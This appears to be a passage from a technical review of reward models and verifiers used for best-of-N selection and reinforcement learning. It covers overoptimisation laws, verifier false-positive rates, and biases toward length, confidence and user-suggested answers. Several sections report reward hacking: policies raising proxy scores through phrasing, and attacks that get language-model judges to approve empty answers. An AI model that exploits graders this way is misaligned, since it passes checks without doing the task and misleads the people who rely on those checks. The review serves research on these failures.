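At N = 2 this depends only on p and the area under the whole curve, which equals the pairwise accuracy A. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N − 1) shrinks to almost nothing except where F and T are both close to 0, so the result depends more and more on the curve's bottom-left corner. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

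p T′(0) / (p T′(0) + 1 − p).

The slope is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. With p = 0.1, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50%, and a slope of 81 gives a limit of 90%. Accuracy approaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or if some share of the correct answers score higher than any wrong answer can. In the worked example, wrong answers dominate the extreme scores, so the slope at the origin is zero and the limit is also zero.

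Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope only decreases from left to right. Accuracy can therefore fall only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct, as happens above 2.45 in the example. The result applies to one question at a time and assumes that candidates are independent and either right or wrong.

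Results at small N can therefore be a poor guide to results at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any reward model whose accuracy settles below 100% and any number of candidates tested, another scorer could match the observed accuracies arbitrarily closely before its accuracy falls to 0, and yet another could match them before its accuracy rises to 100%. Knowing that the ROC curve is concave rules out the fall but not the rise. The part of the curve that determines accuracy at large N is also hard to measure directly. If most candidates are wrong, accuracy at N = 1,000 depends on false-positive rates of around one in a thousand, and 1,000 wrong answers to the question would contain about one example in that range.

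In the experiments, language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families rated answers from 0 to 10, usually with five ratings averaged. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of a handful of grade-school mathematics questions and estimated the ROC curves, which closely predicted best-of-N accuracy. On one question, several raters gave nearly the same accuracy up to N = 3, but their accuracies diverged at larger N. Across the full test set, a 4-billion-parameter rater matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small N but fell behind at larger N, so a comparison at small N alone would have missed the larger rater's advantage.

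### A threshold gives a ceiling

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no ranking among the answers it accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies a procedure that returns one accepted candidate at random and counts the attempt as a failure if the verifier accepts none. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A single draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). On one question, the chance of returning a correct answer is

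(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this is 29% at N = 4, 60% at N = 16 and 67% from about N = 64 onwards. With the same τ but no false positives, it would be 31%, 78% and nearly 100%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the average loss from false positives is at most N times the average f, so the verifier seems almost perfect at small N and the ceiling appears only at larger N.

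*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the remaining shortfall using a single measure of the verifier, Youden's index J = τ − f. If the procedure keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, and nothing limits how far the chosen answers may move from the policy's usual ones, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s). In the example, J is 0.85 and the shortfall is 33 percentage points, which matches the 67% ceiling. Because N does not appear in the formula, a better verifier can reduce this shortfall but more sampling cannot.

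Drawing more samples in this setting does not lower accuracy on a question, but it can lower the value of the result, because a wrong answer may be worse than none. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. They accepted the first program to pass the standard tests, then checked it against a much more thorough set. A correct program scored +1, and an accepted wrong one scored between 0 and −8. With realistic penalties, the best limit on attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero, even if computation was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a larger share of the programs that pass their tests are wrong. Some weaker models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt, however many attempts they made. A developer collecting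 training data loses one example by rejecting every candidate for a problem, but adds a wrong example by accepting a false positive.

### Overoptimisation and distance from the policy

The idea that optimizing a proxy too hard can backfire long predates these results. It is often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language-model reward models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then selected answers using each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

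They needed a common measure of how hard they were selecting, and used the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the original policy. This distance has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the policy could give by score, and let u be the share that an answer beats. The policy produces every u between 0 and 1 equally often. Best-of-N produces u with density N u^(N − 1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

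KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For N = 1,000 it is 5.9, and for N = 60,000 it is 10.0. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. KL divergence measures the strength of the selection but not its quality, because the formula has no term for the reward model and gives the same value for a perfect scorer and a useless one.

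Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward from best-of-N followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and vanishes at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a proxy's gain peaked at N = 16, for example, it would be gone by about N = 4,200. The researchers chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

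Larger proxies and more training comparisons both improved the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same distance. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so overoptimisation is not limited to picking the highest-scoring candidate.

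### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

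√min(log M, K).

The theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving by K can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the scores are. The comparison data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so selection can do no better than finding the best of those 2M. The highest of 2M normal draws is about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, and the limit is somewhat lower because only some of the compared answers are relevant to any one question. The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve the same rate of growth, even when the preference labels are noisy.

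The experiment resembles Gao and colleagues' but uses newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions and increased M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N up to 8,192, averaged over 128 new questions. A curve based on √log M explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in that peak. The fit was weakest with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

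For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted nearly as well as one based on √log M without noise (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noise. Curves that grew as √M or M fitted far worse. The data therefore support slow, logarithm-like growth more firmly than they support the exact square root. Under either form, a developer who wants to select much harder without going past the peak needs a very large increase in data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only 40%.

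The law describes the best achievable gain, so it predicts a plateau once K exceeds log M, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a fall. The two are compatible because a real proxy can do worse than the best possible one, and the new experiment recorded the height of each peak but not the decline after it. Both studies use a reward model as the gold reward, so neither captures mistakes that the large and small models share.

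### Why a low average error is no protection

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error, but a reward model with a small average error can still lead best-of-N to choose bad answers when N is large. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except about one bad answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. That answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 1, higher than any other answer. The mean squared error is only 0.001, because it weights each answer by how often the policy writes it. But best-of-N selects the bad answer whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 1.6% of the time at N = 16, 63% at N = 1,000 and over 99% at N = 5,000.

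Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. They assume that gold and proxy rewards lie in a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and that the mean squared error over the policy's own answers is ε². They compare the expected gold reward of best-of-N with that of a better policy, and call the difference regret. Leaving out constant factors, regret is at most

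C log(1/ε) / N + √(N ε²).

C is a coverage coefficient, which is large when the better policy relies on answers that the current policy rarely writes. More candidates shrink the first term, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but they increase the second, because the reward model has more chances to overrate a bad one. The best N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any sufficiently large N, there are cases with the stated average error where regret grows at about the rate of the second term, so that term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The growth stops when regret reaches the limit set by the reward range.

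On a question with right and wrong answers, the natural better policy is the current one restricted to its correct answers. It makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely as before, so C = 1/p. Since no answer becomes more likely by a larger factor, a stronger guarantee from the same paper applies, and the first term becomes e^(−pN). With p = 0.1 and ε² = 0.001, the two terms sum to 0.33 at N = 16, 0.22 at N = 35 and 1.0 at N = 1,000, where the guarantee is worthless. Because the constants are missing, these numbers show only the shape of the trade-off. A developer also usually can't find the best N this way, since p and ε differ from question to question and measuring them requires correct answers.

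When Huang and colleagues used the open reward model OASST to select answers to grade-school math questions, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, for several policies. They also prove that a more cautious selection rule can avoid the term that grows with N.

These results are consistent with Dorner and colleagues' proof that accuracy never falls when the ROC curve is concave, because a low mean squared error places almost no restriction on the curve near the origin. The reward model with one bad answer in 1,000 has a tiny average error, but its ROC curve starts out flat, so it is not concave. Huang and colleagues' result describes the worst case for a given average error, while the ROC formula gives the exact accuracy but requires measuring the curve.

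### What the results say about heavy tails

A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Published advice on whether heavy tails make selection dangerous seems contradictory, partly because it concerns different tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider how the tail of the reward model's error affects optimization. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more real value than the original model, even under a penalty on KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high real value. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

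In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "tail" to describe the distribution of proxy scores, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. They call a tail "heavy" when many answers score near the maximum. When their tail parameter is 5, about 40% of answers score within 0.01 of the top, while at 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. They conclude that ordinary best-of-N is better suited to light tails and that heavy tails require caution. This result and Kwa and colleagues' similar-sounding conclusion do not support each other, because a score that cannot exceed 1 has no heavy tail in the usual sense.

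Yano and colleagues reject the overall tail of the scores as a guide. In their analysis, best-of-N can keep improving even with heavy-tailed scores, provided that the extreme scores belong mostly to correct answers. In the normal example, correct and wrong answers both have light-tailed scores, yet accuracy falls to zero because the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result does not apply to that example, since real value there is capped at "correct" and the errors in the score depend on whether the answer is right.

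When answers are either right or wrong, comparing the top scores of the two groups gives the more useful explanation, because the selected answer comes from whichever group has the highest score. This explanation is also harder to apply. A developer can plot all the scores without knowing the correct answers, but the plot doesn't show which of the top scores belong to correct candidates. Finding out requires labelled answers from the extreme top of the range, and even a pool of thousands contains only a few of those.

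## How often do reward models misjudge reasoning?

In recent tests, reward models accepted between 2% and 79% of wrong answers or steps, depending on the kind of mistake, the subject, the model that wrote the answer and the score that counted as a pass. Almost all the tests use a fixed set of answers with known labels, so they measure errors on ordinary answers and provide little evidence about the few extreme scores that determine which answer best-of-N selects when N is large. Most of the reward models tested are open and have 72 billion parameters or fewer.

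### What the main tests ask

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench test whether a reward model can pick the better answer. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error, each written in several styles, to test whether a reward model scores a long, well-formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores for five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the public ranking at the time. The five averaged 70.1%, although one was an older model. Only about five percentage points separated the top five models in the public ranking.

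A choice between whole answers doesn't show whether the reward model found the mistake. ProcessBench therefore gives it a step-by-step mathematics solution and asks for the first wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy a on flawed solutions and the accuracy b on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean is low when a model does badly on either sound or flawed solutions. A model that approves 95% of sound solutions but finds the first error in only 5% of flawed ones scores 9.5, although its arithmetic mean is 50.

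In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open process reward models on ProcessBench to compare the results with those from their own new test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored highest at 78.3, and the much smaller Universal-PRM-7B scored 77.8. General language models prompted to find the error now score higher than both. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4, or 84.4 when allowed to reason at length first. These scores may overstate how well all the models find errors, because the solutions in ProcessBench come from language models released in 2024, and stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

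PRMBench uses a language model to plant errors of chosen types in solutions. People check that each error is as intended, and the reward model then judges every step. This gives separate error rates for right and wrong steps, which a single F1 score doesn't show.

### Wrong steps that look right

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports these rates for four process reward models and for GPT-4o, a general model used as a judge. The last column below adds Youden's index J, which is the share of right steps accepted minus the share of wrong steps accepted. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong steps equally often.

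| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.26 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. Suppose a pipeline accepts a ten-step solution only if every step passes, and the model's errors on different steps are independent. Each correct step passes with probability 0.954, so a sound solution passes about 62% of the time (0.954^10). A solution with one wrong step passes about 45% of the time. If half the candidates are sound and the rest each have one wrong step, only about 58% of the accepted solutions are sound.

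Agrawal and colleagues trace this bias toward accepting steps to the imbalance of labels in PRM800K, where about 73% of the steps are correct. A model trained on these labels with cross-entropy gives a score of about 0.73 to a step it cannot judge at all. That is well above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the step passes.

This explanation covers only part of the problem for best-of-N. If every uncertain step gets the same inflated score, the inflation raises all the candidates alike and need not change their order. A developer could also offset it by raising the cut-off. The table suggests that strictness accounts for much of the false-positive rate. GenPRM-7B accepts only 26% of wrong steps, against 69% for Qwen-PRM-7B, but it also rejects nearly half of the right ones, and both models have a J of 0.26. Selection suffers when a wrong step scores higher than a right one. J is a better guide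 to that than the false-positive rate, although it describes the scores at only one cut-off.

Agrawal and colleagues still consider false positives more harmful than false negatives, because false positives limit how accurate a threshold verifier can be, whereas false negatives only increase the number of candidates it needs. They trained a new model that cut the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, which means it still missed nearly half of the planted errors.

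### Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer

A judge can often detect a bad solution without following the reasoning, by solving the problem and comparing answers. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test where this shortcut fails. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways without changing the final answer: removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a language model replace the argument with a circular one. After checking by hand, they had 1,001 flawed solutions with the expected answers.

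In one example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops, leaving out the 15 miles. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 detected the gap but accepted it on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

Sun, Yeo and colleagues ran three process reward models on these solutions, along with Jev, a model that grades each solution as a whole. For the two Qwen models, a solution failed if any step scored below 0.5. The four models' accuracy on the flawed solutions with right answers ranged from 41.6% to 67.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best, with the following results.

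| Type of solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | Accepted | 79.3% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Rejected | 93.8% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | Rejected | 67.8% |
| of which circular arguments | Rejected | 91% |
| of which missing steps | Rejected | 49% |

The other judges did worse on missing steps, with accuracy as low as 18%. A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because when a Qwen model approved a flawed solution, the lowest step score so far stayed above 0.8 on average until the end, about the same as for sound solutions. Best-of-N would therefore have trouble ranking such a solution below a sound one.

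Sun, Yeo and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a correct final answer would affect the scores of a process reward model, which is supposed to judge steps. The first is that each remaining step may be fine by itself, so a model that gives too little weight to earlier steps detects no error, and a deleted step leaves no text to mark down. The second is that training on Monte Carlo labels may contribute to the weakness, because a strong completer can fill a gap without mentioning it, just as it can repair a wrong step. The language-model judge that helped filter the Qwen models' training data is a poor safeguard here, since such judges have the same weakness.

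General models often missed flawed reasoning when the final answer was right. The nine frontier models in the study all solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, yet GPT-5 detected only 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. To test whether the right answers were responsible, the researchers took solutions that had fooled four open models and added one to the final answer. The models then reversed between 50% and 87% of their approvals. The right answer had clearly contributed to those approvals, but changing it also introduced a second, more visible error, so a reversal doesn't prove that the right answer had kept the model from noticing the first.

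Some of the failures on missing steps also depend on what counts as an error. In the study, 195 American adults worked on an easier set of these problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, but did little better than chance on missing steps. ProcessBench's labeling standard is also lenient about missing justifications. A reader may reasonably forgive Henry's missing subtraction, but forgiving a circular argument is harder to defend, and the judges were right about circular arguments 74% to 91% of the time.

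### Outside mathematics

Nearly all open process reward models were trained on mathematics, but they are most needed in subjects that lack answer keys. *LSR-Ben* applies the ProcessBench task to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning, using 3,595 solutions written by 15 language models. Three people marked the first error in each solution, discussed their disagreements, and kept the solution only if at least two of them then agreed.

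| Model | ProcessBench F1 | *LSR-Ben* average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 |

The prompted models' scores are without extended reasoning, which raised GPT-5.5's average to 58.9 and Gemini's to 64.4.

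The two tests differ in solution length as well as subject. Solutions in *LSR-Ben* average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench, and errors are harder to locate in longer solutions, which would lower every model's score. But the best process reward model lost 41 points and Gemini lost 20, so training on mathematics alone probably accounts for much of the difference between those losses. VersaPRM's results support this explanation, because its training covered other subjects and it scored higher than Universal-PRM-7B outside mathematics, despite being far behind on mathematics.

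The low scores come mostly from errors the models missed. On flawed solutions, the four best process reward models passed over the first wrong step 52.7% of the time on average, flagged an earlier, sound step 22.7% of the time, and located the error exactly in the remaining quarter or so. The four best general models missed the error 26.6% of the time and flagged too early 28.6% of the time. The test penalizes flagging the wrong step as much as missing the error, but a wrong flag matters less for best-of-N because the flawed solution still gets a low score. The miss rate is therefore more relevant here, and it was about twice as high for the process reward models as for the general models.

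The errors that the reward models missed most often were false statements about the subject itself, such as an incorrect fact about a chemical. They missed 67.2% of these. A reward model can use what it learned from mathematics to check whether 17 × 4 is 68, but not whether a reaction releases heat. The models scored lowest on abductive reasoning, a branch of logic that infers the most likely cause of an observation. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.5 on it, while Gemini scored 71.3.

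### Style, length and wording

Reward models also respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its correctness. Fein and colleagues looked for such biases by changing one feature at a time. To study length, they collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of grade-school problems, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to about 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding.

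None of the five reward models judged correctness independently of length. The older model, built on DeBERTa, could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when padding made that answer longer, so its apparent skill came from a preference for length. Several newer models often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think that the correction went too far.

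Expressing doubt had a larger effect. When a correct answer began by admitting that the writer was not entirely sure, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, all five models scored the confident version higher. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer in the question. The reward models then scored the user's wrong answer above the right one on 24% to 63% of the questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest rate. All five models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlation between the scores and how typical the text was averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

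A measurable bias need not cause many wrong choices. Fein and colleagues used the same reward models to pick from 64 answers to grade-school problems, then removed the part of each model's internal state that tracked length. This almost eliminated the link between length and score but raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length explained few of the bad picks on those problems. It could matter more where candidates differ more in length or where answers are not clearly right or wrong.

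*HARVE* (2026) tests a wider range of tricks by pairing a good answer with a version altered to exploit the reward model. Eight open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each model did poorly on at least one kind of alteration. In the hedge stripping category, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, which is consistent with the penalty for expressed doubt in the other study. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

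Wording affects process reward models as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment from *Reward Under Attack* (2026) in which a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against a process reward model. The policy's scores rose during training, but rephrasing its answers removed 43% of the gain. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from learning how to phrase answers. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily real improvement, because a flawed argument can keep its high score after rewording. The survey also records attacks that deliberately exploited such weaknesses to make language-model judges approve answers with no content.

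### Errors in both directions

Most of these results concern wrong answers that score too high, but some reward models mainly score correct answers too low. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated how often three open reward models make each kind of error. For mathematics, they set aside a fifth of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, which left 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. For code, they inserted bugs into working programs from APPS, a set of programming problems. They then used a threshold on each model's scores to classify answers as correct or wrong.

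The table gives the false-positive rate (FP) and the false-negative rate (FN). Its last two columns show how these rates would affect a training set if half or a tenth of the candidates were correct.

| Reward model | Task | Wrong accepted (FP) | Correct rejected (FN) | Accepted answers correct, p = 0.5 | Accepted answers correct, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% | 77% |
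| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 76% | 26% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% | 59% | 14% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejected two in five correct answers but accepted only about 15 of the 747 wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for collecting training data when generating more candidates takes little compute. RM-Mistral-7B accepted more than half of the faulty programs. On hard problems where only 10% of candidates are correct, filtering with it would raise that share to just 14%.

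The same false-positive rate makes a much larger share of accepted answers wrong on hard questions, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones there. Even AceMath's 2% would make nearly a quarter of the accepted answers wrong at p = 0.1. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) reports this effect in a study of how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. A method that nearly doubled the share of problems solved on the hardest set lost almost all of its advantage when the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts.

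AceMath's 2% is probably optimistic, because changing a number often leaves a solution that contradicts itself, whereas a policy's natural mistakes can stay consistent to the end. The threshold also affects how the errors divide between the two columns, but it can't explain all of the difference between the two mathematics models, whose J values are 0.59 for AceMath and 0.46 for the Llama model.

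Language models that give a verdict in words more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 competition problems in which such a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that compared final answers with a key accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Such programs typically make this error when they don't recognise an equivalent way of writing an answer.

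### Stronger writers and harder questions

An error rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem in a collection that included 2,347 mathematics questions. Each then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, reasoning in words before accepting or rejecting an answer, without seeing the answer key. The judges were ordinary language models prompted for the task, not trained reward models, so the results apply most directly to generative reward models.

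Judges were much worse at catching wrong answers from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared them on problems that every answer-writing model had gotten wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't simply reflect stronger models failing on different problems. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made superficial errors, while strong ones might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so that the omission was the only error a judge could notice.

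Suppose both writers answer correctly half the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepts every correct answer. Then 76% of the accepted answers would be right with the weaker writer and 55% with the stronger one, only slightly above the 50% expected with no check. In practice, a stronger writer makes fewer mistakes, which partly makes up for the judge's failure to catch them. The comparison is also between different models rather than successive versions of one policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet directly measured whether a policy's mistakes become harder to catch in this way during reinforcement learning.

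Judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's false-negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. A pipeline that discards every rejected answer would therefore lose about half of its correct solutions for the hardest problems, where it has the fewest.

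Zhou and colleagues found one reason for these errors in the judges' written explanations. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were given. If the answers differed, a judge could trust the wrong one. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. The same habit helps to explain why judges approve bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, since a judge has little reason to examine the steps when the answers match.

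A more capable judge is a partial remedy. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, judges' verdicts became steadily more accurate as the judges' own ability to solve problems increased. On hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, averaged over right and wrong answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained reward models seem to do no better on hard problems. Bae reports that most of those tested barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

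## Does a high benchmark score make a reward model a good selector or teacher?

A high benchmark score is usually good evidence that a reward model will select well, but much weaker evidence that training a policy against its scores will improve the policy. On a benchmark, the reward model ranks fixed sets of answers, mostly from other models. In best-of-N selection, it must rank a good answer first among N candidates from one policy. In reinforcement learning, the score of every sampled answer changes the policy, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order.

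### Other authors' answers and the policy's own

The answers in a benchmark usually come from several sources. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from 20 language models and some from people, and some of its bad answers came from a model told to include subtle errors. Differences in length, layout or tone can help a reward model find the better answer. Best-of-N candidates from a single policy share most of these features, and the only important difference between them may be one wrong step.

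Researchers therefore distinguish on-policy accuracy, measured on pairs of answers from the policy in use, from off-policy accuracy, measured on pairs from other sources. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one can rise while the other falls. They trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The training pairs came from the policy itself for some questions and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers, for the rest. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward.

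| Questions with pairs from the policy | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A benchmark made from UltraFeedback would put the last of these reward models first, although it was the worst at comparing the policy's own answers. (The last column, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's answers are spread, becomes important in reinforcement learning.)

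Even on-policy pairwise accuracy overstates how often a reward model finds the best of many candidates, because the best one has to outscore all the others. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to different preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. The strongest model tested picked the best of four answers only about 49% of the time. That is close to the 47% expected from 70% pairwise accuracy if one answer is good, three are bad, and the scores of good and bad answers are normally distributed with equal spread. With one good answer among 16, the expected rate falls to 19%.

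### How well benchmarks predict selection

The best evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from Malik and colleagues' own test of RewardBench 2. They had one 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 candidates for each question in seven test sets, then had 113 reward models each choose among the same candidates. The test sets covered mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. The benchmark's mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and code especially well.

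A correlation across 113 models of widely varying quality mainly shows that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark orders the best models correctly, which matters to a developer choosing from the top of a public ranking. The experiment also used only one policy.

Other tests found weaker relationships. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of personal preferences with their best-of-N performance. The highest rank correlation was 0.26, and the other two benchmarks reached only 0.09. All the reported correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were ranked, so these estimates are probably very noisy.

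### A reward model trained on the policy's own errors

Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, examined the effect of changing only a reward model's training pairs. Their reward model is a scoring head, a single linear layer that turns the internal state of a frozen vision-language model into a score. The first heads learned from edited captions. A program changed a detail in a real caption, such as the colour of a fence, and the head learned to score the original higher.

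These heads had learned to compare captions with altered copies, and when the researchers planted such copies among a policy's captions, the heads scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. But when the heads selected from 16 captions the policy had written, the selected captions were no more truthful than the one the policy produced without selection. The ability to detect a planted error did not help much in choosing among captions that each had different merits and faults.

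Li and colleagues then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own candidates, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. About 70% of the pairs came from questions about images and the rest from captions. They tested the new head on two sets of caption prompts with two policies. Without selection, about 37% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. When the head chose from 16 candidates, this fell by 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). A perfect selector would have reduced it to about 8%, so the head achieved roughly a sixth of the possible improvement.

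On VL-RewardBench, however, the new head scored 61.5%, while two of the heads trained on edited captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The researchers' explanation is that benchmark pairs contrast other models' answers and resemble the edited captions more than they resemble the policy's own mistakes. The new head did score slightly higher on the reasoning part of another benchmark, MMRB2.

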